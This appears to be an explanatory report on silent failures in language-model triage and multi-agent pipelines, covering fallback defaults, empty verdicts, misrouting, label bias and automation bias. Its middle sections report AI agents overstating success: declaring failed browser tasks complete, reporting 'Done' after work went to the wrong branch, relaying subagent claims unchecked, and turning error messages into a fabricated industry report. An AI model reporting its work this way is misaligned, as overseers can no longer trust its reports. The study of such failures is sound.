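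*NovelAPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding models, uses a language model to sort failed programs by cause. If the model's reply is malformed, the code defaults to one of two ordinary categories, depending on whether the program mentions a particular function. Unless the code records the substitution, nobody can later tell the default from a real classification. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) handled unreadable replies more safely. It labelled them "unknown", scored them as failures and reported how many there were, which was none in 72,620.

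Even a rarely used default can concentrate harm on a few groups. In *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual test of language models, fewer than 0.03% of replies remained unreadable after a second model tried to interpret them. But 34% of those unreadable replies were in Basque, and one model produced 47% of them. A pipeline that treated such replies as routine would send some groups of customers down the cheap path far more often than others.

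The rule for setting thresholds also applies here. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 replies each day are unreadable, and 2% of the items behind them are serious, as in the pipeline as a whole. If a needless escalation carries a penalty of 1 and a miss carries a penalty of 50, treating all 500 items as routine gives a total penalty of 500, nearly the same as the 490 from escalating them all. But hard items are often long or oddly written, and may produce more broken replies than routine ones. If 10% of the items with unreadable replies are serious, defaulting to "routine" gives a penalty of 2,500, and escalating gives 450.

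*PolicyGuard* (2026) applies this reasoning to a filter that looks for confidential data in prompts to coding assistants. The filter blocks the prompt if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, fails to connect, or returns an unreadable reply or an unknown decision. The paper's justification is that a leak cannot be undone, while a false alarm only inconveniences a developer.

Escalating on every error can overwhelm the strong path during an outage. The example pipeline receives about 4,200 items an hour, so a two-hour outage would send its specialists about 8,400 items, and they handle only 6,700 a day. A third route, "unsure", can hold these items until the triage model recovers or another model has checked them. Someone has to be responsible for that queue, or it will become a second set-aside pile.

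Holding an item also works better than attaching a warning to it, according to *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026). The study gave AI agents well-formed responses that contained a wrong number. Unprotected agents gave wrong answers 74.0% of the time, and attaching a warning to suspect results barely changed that rate. Withholding the suspect number reduced it to 1.7%, because the agents declined to answer. When a quarter of the responses were faulty, agents with this protection completed only 67% of the tasks, and 3.3% of their answers were wrong.

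### The empty verdict

A reply that the code can read may still be empty. *The Day My AI SOC Went Quiet*, a personal blog post, describes how empty replies disabled a security operations centre (SOC), which reviews an organisation's alerts about possible attacks. In this SOC, a language model reviewed each alert and posted a card in the team's chat room with its verdict, reasoning and recommended action.

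One afternoon the computer running the main model failed. The software switched to a backup model on another machine, as designed, and every request returned the success code. But the backup was poor at filling in structured forms and left every field of its verdicts blank. The code that built the cards posted one only if the verdict field contained something, so it treated each blank verdict as nothing to report.

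No card appeared for most of an hour. The dashboards were green, and the logs showed that the software had finished processing each alert. The engineer learned of the problem when a colleague asked whether the bot was having a slow day, then spent about 20 minutes investigating the chat service before checking whether the main model was running. The centre recovered by itself when the main model came back, so without the colleague's question the gap might have gone unexplained.

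The engineer made three repairs. An empty or partial verdict now raises an error, which triggers an alert and lets the pipeline retry or escalate. The failover software can now switch to the other model when a reply is unusable, not only when the connection is lost. A scheduled program sends an artificial alert through the whole pipeline and pages the engineer if no card appears within a few minutes.

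These repairs catch missing verdicts but not wrong ones. If the backup had filled in "benign" every time, the verdicts would have passed the new check and the artificial alert would have produced its card. Catching that would require an artificial alert that describes an obvious attack, and a check that its card shows a "malicious" verdict. The account comes from one engineer, who also publishes the failover software, and nobody else has confirmed it, but the mechanism is easy to reproduce from the code in the post.

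### Twenty-two silent failures in one system

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, gives the most detailed record of silent failures in a running language-model system. The system is a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, uses eight model providers and sends its results over WhatsApp and Discord. Wu collected every incident between 9 April and 2 June 2026 that had gone on for some time while all automated indicators were green, and that had ended with a full written analysis. There were 22, which Wu sorted into five classes by mechanism:

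| Class | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the environment | 1 | A standard tool on the production Mac stopped at malformed text, which disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
| Wrong design assumptions | 4 | A component looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or diluted | 5 | An exhausted quota reached the operator as "502: Bad Gateway" |
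| Fabrication | 4 | Error messages became a report about an industry crisis |
| Missed steps and blind diagnostic tools | 8 | Backups failed for 60 days |

In the quota incident, the cause of the failure was lost as the error passed from one program to the next. The main model's provider had become unavailable, and the replacement failed because other jobs had used up its free allowance. The replacement's reply included that reason. One program wrapped the reply in a general gateway error, the next discarded the text, and the last kept only the code number. The operator received the same uninformative alert two days running. Each program had handled the error reasonably, but none had passed on the cause, so Wu introduced a rule requiring every program to do so.

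In the fabrication incidents, a language model turned an error into normal-looking content, a behaviour Wu calls "fail-plausible". A malformed character in some scraped text cut a request short, and the model service rejected it with an error message. A logging function wrote that message to the channel that carried results, so the system stored it as data. Another model, instructed to find common themes in about 290 notes, found the error messages among them and wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. The most important repair was a single instruction that sent log messages to a separate channel.

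The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the assistant wrote "task complete" in a file that happened to control the system's replies. This made the model answer every message with a bare acknowledgement, which another program then removed. In the 60-day case, the operating system was blocking access to the backup disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, whose empty output looked like a normal result.

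About 70% of the failures came to light when someone read the system's output. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 automated checks. Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents and found that the checks in place at the time would have prevented none of them and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, no check covered the kind of problem that occurred. Checks added afterwards would wholly or partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15.

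The study covers eight weeks of one system on one computer, and its author, Wu, is the system's operator. Claude, Anthropic's AI system, helped build the assistant, write the incident analyses and draft the paper. Wu and Claude classified the incidents without an independent coder. Wu presents the 70% as a rough share and says it may reflect an unusually attentive operator.

The way Wu selected the incidents also affects the scores. A problem that a check caught at once would not have entered the collection, so a score close to 0 of 15 was likely. The score of 13 of 15 comes from checks that the operators wrote with those incidents in mind. Neither figure measures how well such checks work in general. The mechanisms are better supported than the percentages because Wu published every incident analysis along with the code.

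### Success reported by the component itself

In one of Wu's incidents, the status file for a weekly review always recorded that the language model had worked. When the model call failed, a simple script assembled leftover headings into something resembling a review, and the job still reported success. The output was plausible enough to pass casual inspection for weeks.

Agents can also report success on tasks they have failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) altered web tasks so that the usual steps no longer worked. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared the task complete in 99–100% of runs on these altered tasks, but 54–85% of those runs had failed. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return, received a forged success response, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status.

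Coding agents can do the work well and deliver it to the wrong place. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had created a new branch in the main project, but the request was about a branch in a contributor's own copy. In that study, 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success.

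Agents can also pass on false reports from other agents. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that, according to Anthropic's own documentation, Claude Opus 5 may relay claims from subordinate agents without checking them.

The repair is to have a separate program check the result where it should appear. After a product return, the program reads the order's status, and after an escalation, it confirms that the fraud team has an open case with the right number. These programs also need to be tested. Wu found 67 checks that had passed for months because they were running empty code. Wu discovered them only after introducing a fault to test a new check and seeing that nothing happened.

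### Errors that spread between agents

Many pipelines now pass an item through several agents, and researchers have begun to measure how errors move between them. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged, delayed or removed messages between agents in more than 29,000 runs. Among the 8,335 failed runs with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate sign of trouble.

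The share of failures that were silent depended strongly on the kind of damage. When a message arrived in a valid format but with some of its content missing, 76.2% of the failures were silent. When the message that should have carried the evidence to the next agent arrived too late or not at all, none were. Work can continue after an incomplete message but not after a lost one. A wrong route is more like an incomplete message, since the label is valid and the item arrives.

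Some of these failures are less serious than they sound. Zhou and colleagues could count a run as failed if required evidence was missing, even if the final answer was right. In their main example, the checking agent accepted the message even though three pieces of evidence were missing, but the final answer matched the expected one.

Errors also become harder to detect as agents rework them. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, inserted 346 wrong figures into a chain of four agents that wrote financial reports. A researcher agent extracted figures, an analyst calculated changes, a writer produced the text and a reviewer checked it for consistency. By the final report, a wrong cost had become a growth rate and a sentence about supply problems. GPT-4o, auditing without access to the correct figures, flagged 72.0% of the errors in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in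 the final report.

With no checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures remained at the end. With a check on the finished report, 58.4% remained, and with checks after each hand-over, 16.2% remained. The comparison somewhat unfairly favours the earlier checks, because they could correct errors and the final check could not. The checks also compared numbers with known reference values, but a triage pipeline has no such reference for the correct route.

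The check after the first agent caught 75.4% of the errors, and the two later checks raised the total to only 76.9%. If the checks had failed independently, the three together should have caught about 89%. An error that gets past one check is likely to get past another of the same kind, so a second, similar triage model probably won't catch most of what the first one misses.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out that scoring only the final answer hides which agents amplified an error and which corrected it. They measured how individual agents responded to errors and used those measurements to predict how errors would spread through the system. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the actual results, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method.

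### Later stages that inherit the first route

A wrong route can last for a whole conversation if the router chooses only once. If the bank's customer wrote again to say that her phone still had no signal, the same small model would answer. Anthropic's routing fault in 2025 persisted in a similar way.

Later stages can recover from an early mistake if they receive the original item. Bu, Peng and colleagues tested this in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (2026) by giving 120 arithmetic problems to a chain of four agents and inserting a wrong value at the first. A chain built on the model Qwen3-14B kept 37% of its normal accuracy when each later agent saw only the previous agent's output, and 69% when the later agents also saw the original problem.

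Most of the gain came from showing the problem to the next agent in the chain, which added about 60 tokens per item. Adding an inspector that could not see the problem did not help, and on two of the four models tested it changed no answers. Passing along the full record of earlier outputs could not replace showing the problem, because the record contained the error.

The experiment used fairly small models and one kind of error, and on one of the four models the error had no measurable effect. On three of the four, a single call to the model was also more accurate than the undamaged four-agent chain, so splitting up the task had already reduced accuracy. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution, which is to give the bank's small model the customer's whole message, including the last line, and not just the label "payment dispute".

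The small model also needs a way to send the message back. Relying on it to recognise its own limits is risky because small models are so overconfident. But Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found that most of the models they tested predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete, even though all were overconfident. A bank could therefore have the small model return a message even when its uncertainty is slight, and add fixed triggers such as a second message from the same customer. Returned items should bypass triage and go to the strong path, because the triage model would probably score the same text 0.12 again. If this caught half of the 200 daily misses, success on serious items would rise from 89.5% to about 92%.

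### When agents choose the route

Some systems have no separate router, and the agents decide among themselves where to send work. *CypherMAS* (Kostromin, Sakhovskiy and Budennyy, 2026) tested how reliably they do this. Each of up to 25 agents received a coded message that only one other agent could decode. It had to get the message to that agent, often through several others, and get the answer back. Because the researchers knew the shortest path, they could classify every message as correctly sent, misrouted, dropped or repeated.

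These are some of the results for 25 agents in a line, using messages with a fixed format:

| Model | Agents that succeeded | Misrouted messages | Dropped requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3% | 40% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1% | 33% | 0.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1% | 2% | 23% |
| Devstral-2-24B | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Gemma4-31B | 85% | 0.4% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 91% | 4% | 0% |

The two small Qwen models sent a third or more of their messages the wrong way. gpt-oss-20b rarely did so, but when several requests arrived together, it handled one and discarded the rest. Devstral had excellent misrouting and dropping rates, but those rates count only messages that were sent. It almost never succeeded, because 85% of its agents failed to send their coded message.

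The task is artificial, with perfect connections and only three runs per setting, so the percentages will not carry over to a bank's message queue. The larger models did well, but operators usually put small, cheap models at the front of the pipeline.

*Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) tested routing on requests closer to real work. A coordinating program had to send each of 351 requests about computer operations to one of four specialised agents. Of these requests, 289 belonged to one agent, so a router that sent everything to that agent would have been right 82% of the time. Almost all of the 289 began with the word "map", so a simple keyword rule scored well.

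The keyword rules did badly on requests for database queries. Many of these began with "Show me", and the rules sent them to the charting agent or to no agent. A language model routed most of them correctly. The combined router had high overall accuracy, but it applied the keyword rules first and used the model only if no rule matched. When a rule matched wrongly, the request went to the wrong agent even if the model would have routed it correctly.

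An engineer could find this fault quickly if the pipeline recorded whether a keyword rule, a model's score, a default or a fallback chose each route. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that does part of this by logging what triggered each fallback. It separates technical failures, such as timeouts, from cases where the rules allowed no action, because different teams have to fix the two kinds of problem.

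Somebody also has to look at the stored reasons. When Wu's component ran without its filter for five days, the log recorded the fallback, but nobody read it. Bayizere counted 13 occasions in the KinyaMed project when the software or its documentation had correctly recorded a fact that went unread until something unrelated drew attention to it. A daily count of routes by reason is easier to notice than a line in a log. If defaults normally route 500 items a day and the count jumps to 5,000, an engineer can start looking for the cause before knowing whether any of those items was serious.

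## Why the usual alarms stay quiet

A daily count of routes can reveal a fault that diverts thousands of items, but it reveals much less when the triage model misjudges a few hundred. Most other indicators have the same weakness. The main reason is a lack of labels, or records of whether each item needed the strong path. The pipeline gets labels for the items it escalates, because specialists look at them, but almost never for the items it sets aside.

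### Recall based on known cases

In the pipeline with 100,000 items a day, specialists open all 6,700 escalated items and find that 1,800 were serious. The other 200 serious items are in the set-aside pile. Suppose ten of those customers complain, and the bank works out that a specialist should have handled their messages. The bank now knows of 1,810 serious items, so its dashboard shows recall of 1,800/1,810, or 99.4%. True recall is 1,800/2,000, or 90%.

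The arithmetic is correct for the cases the bank knows about, but nearly all of those are the model's own successes. If R is the true recall and k is the share of misses that come to light, the dashboard will show

R / (R + k × (1 − R)).

With k at 5%, as in this example, the dashboard hardly reacts to large changes:

| True recall | Serious items escalated | Misses | Misses that come to light | Recall on the dashboard |
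|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,800 | 200 | 10 | 99.4% |
| 80% | 1,600 | 400 | 20 | 98.8% |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 95.2% |

A model that missed half of all serious items would still appear to catch 95% of them. Apparent recall also rises when complaining gets harder. If the bank made its complaint form hard to find and only five misses were discovered, the figure would rise to 99.7%.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It occurs when a test result influences who gets the definitive examination that would show whether it was right. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among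 the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It applies the rate of disease among the examined patients with a given test result to everyone with that result. Two-thirds of the biopsies after abnormal scans found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people with abnormal scans probably have it. One in eight of the biopsies after normal scans found cancer, so about 50 of the 400 people with normal scans probably have it too. The scan's corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. In a study of real patients, *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the recall of needle tests for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

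The method assumes that nothing except the test result influenced who was examined. Complaints break this assumption, because customers who have lost money are more likely to complain than customers who got what they needed. If the bank reopened 50 set-aside cases after complaints and found that ten were misses, the correction would apply that 20% rate to the whole pile of 93,300, giving 18,660 misses and recall of 8.8%. It would replace a recall figure that was far too high with one that is far too low. The assumption would hold if the bank chose the cases at random.

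The correction also becomes unstable when examiners find few misses. In the scan example, corrected recall is 57% if five of the 40 biopsies after normal scans show cancer, 77% if two do, 87% if one does and 100% if none do. Cronin and Vickers describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% recall after correction. The researchers had found no misses among the women they examined, and a single miss would have lowered the figure to 70%.

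In simulated screening programmes with 5,000 patients, about 10% of the patients had the definitive examination. Accuracy here is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. A good triage model makes the estimates even less precise because it leaves few misses to find.

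### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Computer scientists call a closely related problem "selective labels", which Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised in 2017. It occurs whenever a decision determines which outcomes become known. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would have returned for trial only if the judge released that defendant. The judge may also have acted on something missing from the records, such as the defendant's manner in court, so released defendants can differ from detained ones in ways the data doesn't show.

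Statisticians have ways to correct for this, but the usual ones require every case to have had some chance of getting a label. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this requirement is rarely met, because the cases that people find easy to dismiss never get a label. A triage model with a fixed threshold is an extreme example, because a message that scores below the threshold cannot reach a specialist unless something outside the model intervenes.

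Without such assumptions, the data may support only a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives ranges for some measures of performance, and single estimates only under added assumptions about which labels are missing. For the bank, the range would be almost useless, because recall could be anywhere from 1.9%, if every unchecked item were serious, to 99.4%, if every one were routine.

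Selective labels can also cause a model to learn the wrong thing. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The training data came from emergency patients whose doctors had ordered cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models were fairly good at predicting which of these patients would then have a procedure to restore blood flow, with AUCs of 0.74 to 0.77.

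The researchers then ran the models on patients whose doctors had ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. They had no equivalent label for these patients, so they checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. The AUCs were between 0.38 and 0.48, below the 0.5 that random scores would give, which means that patients who went on to have an event tended to get lower scores than those who did not.

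Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose whom to test. A patient with a normal-looking ECG usually gets the invasive test only if something else is worrying, such as the symptoms or a blood result. Among tested patients, a normal-looking ECG can therefore be associated with a high risk of disease, and a model given only the ECG learns that association. The association disappears or reverses among patients whose doctors saw no reason to test them.

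A model trained to recognise unstable angina, which may leave no trace on an ECG, had the clearest reversal. Among untested patients, 34.3% of those in its lowest-scoring tenth had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of those in its highest-scoring tenth. Models trained on types of heart attack kept AUCs of 0.68 to 0.71. Part of the drop for the original three models may come from the change of outcome, since a cardiac event is only a rough sign of a missed diagnosis. But a simulation that used the same outcome throughout also produced a reversal.

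The bank could make the same mistake if it trained a model on its specialists' case files. Suppose some bland messages reach the specialists only because a branch clerk noticed something odd about the account. Bland wording would then be correlated with fraud in the files. The model could learn to treat bland messages as suspicious and alarming ones as safe, and it would still do well when tested on other messages from the same files.

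### Why the daily numbers barely move

Operators without labels often watch volumes instead, such as the share of items escalated each day. That share can stay almost the same while recall falls:

| What happens | Misses | True recall | Escalated share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A normal day | 200 | 90% | 6.70% |
| The model overlooks 100 more serious items | 300 | 85% | 6.60% |
| The model overlooks 200 more serious items | 400 | 80% | 6.50% |
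| It overlooks 200 more and also escalates 200 more routine items | 400 | 80% | 6.70% |
| 200 cases of a new fraud arrive and the model misses them all | 400 | 81.8% | 6.69% |

The number of escalated items would vary by chance even if nothing about the work changed. If each of n items has the same probability p of escalation, the standard deviation of the daily count is √(n × p × (1 − p)). With 100,000 items a day and p at 6.7%, that is about 79 items. A loss of 100 escalations is about 1.3 standard deviations, too small to prompt an investigation.

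Doubling the misses removes 200 escalations, or about 2.5 standard deviations. A drop that large would occur by chance on about one day in 175, so a careful analyst might notice it, especially if it lasted all week. But this calculation assumes the mix of messages never changes. If paydays and holidays normally move the count by 300, a drop of 200 will look ordinary. And when the extra misses come from a new kind of fraud, escalations don't drop, because the model still escalates everything it used to.

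Specialists may see a change in their work and misread it. Normally 26.9% of the items they receive are serious. If the model starts missing 200 more serious items, that share falls to 24.6%. A manager could reasonably conclude that the model is producing too many false alarms and raise the threshold, which would make the model miss even more serious items.

Savings are easy to measure. The tianpan.co blog post *Your Model Router Is a Load Balancer That Cannot See the Load* argues that budget reviews therefore reward routing decisions that save money, while lost quality gets attention only when someone complains loudly enough. The post offers no supporting data.

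### Outcomes that arrive late

Even the few labels that complaints provide may come too late to help. Suppose that of the ten complaints about a given day's misses, one arrives within a week and nine over the next three months. The dashboard will then show recall of 1,800/1,801 for last week, or 99.9%. If the misses double, two complaints will arrive within the week, and the dashboard will show 1,600/1,602, which also rounds to 99.9%. By the time all the complaints about the first bad day have arrived, three months later, the model will have missed about 18,000 more serious items than it would have at the old rate.

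Recent weeks also look better than older ones because fewer complaints about them have had time to arrive. A manager who compares this month with last quarter may see an improvement while the model is getting worse.

Many items never get a label showing whether they were routed correctly. According to tianpan.co, people who use a spam filter eventually mark the messages it missed, and a company that predicts which customers will leave eventually finds out. But checking whether a cheap model's answer was good enough usually requires running the stronger model on the same request and comparing the answers. Users' behaviour gives only weak hints, because a chatbot user who gives up after one bad answer leaves the same short record as one who got a good answer. The bank closes a case after two days without a reply, so it counts both as successes.

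### Averages that hide one group

A triage model can miss most of one customer group's serious messages with little effect on the overall figures. Suppose 3% of the bank's messages are in Portuguese, including 60 of the 2,000 serious items. A model update reduces recall on Portuguese messages from 90% to 30%. Daily misses in this group rise from six to 42, but overall recall falls only from 90% to 88.2%. The bank could easily dismiss a drop that small, even if it had a label for every item.

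The bank's actual indicators would change less. The number of escalated items would fall by 36, less than half a standard deviation. If 5% of misses lead to a complaint, about two Portuguese-speaking customers a day would complain. Fewer might complain if the complaint form were only in English.

Breaking the figures down by language helps only if the labels are equally complete in each language. Schubert and colleagues cite research by Chang and colleagues (2022) showing that when doctors test some groups less than others, the resulting labels are biased. In the bank's records, a group whose members rarely complained would seem to have few serious problems.

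### Retraining on the router's own logs

Retraining a weak triage model on recent traffic may not fix it, because the model's own decisions have shaped that traffic's labels. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an existing policy sends each query to one model and the training data contain no outcomes for the others.

Suppose 1,000 messages a day mention a lost phone signal, and 100 of them involve fraud. The true risk is 10%, well above the 2% threshold that the bank's costs justify. The current model gives all 1,000 low scores and sends them down the cheap path. Complaints reveal five of the frauds, and the software records the other 995 cases as routine, so the risk in the log is 0.5%. A new model that learned perfectly from this log would score such messages at 0.5%, below even the correct threshold, and would keep setting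 them aside. Its decisions would then produce the same kind of log for the next retraining.

The log records needless escalations much more reliably than missed ones. When the model escalates a routine message, a specialist opens it and marks it as routine, and the next version learns not to escalate similar messages. Most missed escalations go uncorrected, so repeated retraining can make the model escalate less and less.

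According to tianpan.co, the first sign of this problem is usually that retraining has little effect. The team adds three months of new data, gets a router that behaves almost like the old one, and concludes that the router is stable.

*RouterWorld* (2026) provides a way to study this in simulation. In one setting, a router trains in stages and receives feedback only for the models it chose, as it would in a live service. The simulator stores the outcomes for every model but hides those for the models the router didn't choose. In another setting, the router learns from a log in which the models were chosen at random, so an earlier router's choices can't have shaped the data.

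Retraining does not always make the pipeline steadily worse. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) models a cascade in which a checker accepts or rejects a small model's answers. Retraining the small model on the errors the checker catches also removes some of the errors it misses, because the small model improves in general. Reusing wrongly accepted answers as training labels brings some errors back. After eight rounds in one run, the cascade still delivered wrong answers 29.6% of the time, which was better than with no retraining but worse than it could have been without the wrong labels. The analysis assumes that the mix of questions and the kinds of errors the checker misses stay the same, so it doesn't cover drift.

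### Whether people downstream notice

People who work with the software's output may catch misses that the software cannot detect, but experiments suggest that they often overlook errors even when they read it. In Wu's study of a personal assistant, people found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the system's output. The experiments concern automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output despite signs that it is wrong.

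In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their leading diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others.

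The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Users might soon stop trusting a real product that was wrong so often.

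In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a much smaller effect among 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their results overall, but about 7% of the time an expert abandoned a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent.

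People also catch some kinds of error less often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The workers caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the reporting rules. The experiment used just ten tables, so the low figure may partly reflect one very hard table. A misrouted message is more like this last kind of error, because the reply looks correct and only someone who knows about phone-number theft would see the problem.

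Requiring the workers to replace each figure they rejected with the right one made them reject fewer. This did not reduce their overall accuracy, because they also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no clear difference. Workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Some of this research may exaggerate the danger. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers with little reason to care about the result. This difference cannot fully explain the findings, because the radiologists and pathologists were experts too, although no patient depended on their answers.

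Warnings can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors, showed half of them ChatGPT's general accuracy and a coloured rating for each recommendation. Those doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The rating came from three other language models, so a pipeline that copied this would have to run three more models on every item it checked.

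### The call screeners in Allegheny County

The best evidence that people can catch a model's mistakes comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers there decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that summarises a family's public records as a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would be removed from home, it marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss it.

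For some time, the tool miscalculated some scores because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for information that was in the records. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done.

The workers often did not follow the wrong scores. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the calls whose true score was higher, but only around 30% of the others. They investigated about the same share of the calls that should have been mandatory, however low the displayed score was. They investigated 66% of all calls that the tool marked as mandatory, but 57% of those it had marked by mistake.

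De-Arteaga and colleagues think this worked mainly because the workers had other information. They knew what the caller had said and could open the original records, which still contained the correct values. They had also done the job before the tool existed. Someone trained only with the scores might be less able to work without them.

The study looked back at past decisions, so it can't prove which of these conditions mattered. Many of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. Among investigated calls with scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers offered services to more than half of the families whose risk the tool had underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest. This is evidence that the workers' choices were good, but *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that at such hotlines, the outcome is known only for the calls that workers choose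 to investigate.

The workers also seem to have compensated for the fault without discovering it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers might have found it if the tool had displayed the values behind each score. A worker who overrides a strange score may protect one child while the software keeps producing wrong scores for others.

Above all, a worker handled every call in the study, whatever its score. Even among calls with the lowest displayed scores, the workers chose to investigate around 30%. If the county had let the tool close those calls automatically, nobody would have had the chance to disagree. Automated triage works this way. The bank's specialists never see the 93,300 messages that are not escalated. Even if they judged every message they received perfectly, they would correct all 4,900 needless escalations but none of the 200 misses, so recall would still be 90%.

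## Documented failures: what was misrouted, for how long, and who noticed

The call screeners in Allegheny County could resist wrong scores because they handled every call themselves. Staff seldom had that chance in the live routing failures that companies and public bodies have described in detail, and the people waiting for a result were usually the first to notice. Four of the six cases below are faults in live services. The other two are evaluations of medical triage tools, in which outside researchers found misses by comparing the tools' output with their own separately established answers.

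### Claude requests on the wrong servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025. Anthropic runs its Claude models on several kinds of hardware, and routing software decides which group of servers gets each request. The software began sending some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words), a feature the company was still preparing. Short requests sent to those servers got worse answers. This was an infrastructure fault, because the software was supposed to sort requests by the input length they needed and did not judge their difficulty.

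At first the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across machines, sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. It was much lower for customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

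About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A small share of misrouted requests can affect a large share of users. If every message had an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouting. But in practice, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had long stretches of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong.

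Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, tracked performance, made spot checks and released changes to a small group of users first, but none of these revealed the problem. Anthropic says one reason is that Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, so a task can still end in a correct answer. It also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Random variation in benchmark scores could have hidden the misrouting. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of a benchmark's 1,000 questions correctly. If each run used new questions, chance alone would move the score by about 1.3 points (one standard deviation). Sending 0.8% of the questions to the wrong servers would lower the score by about 0.6 points, even if the model failed all of them. A benchmark run directly on a correctly configured server would show no drop, even during the hour when 16% of live requests were misrouted.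 Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like this one, which suggests that its earlier tests did not regularly pass through the faulty route.

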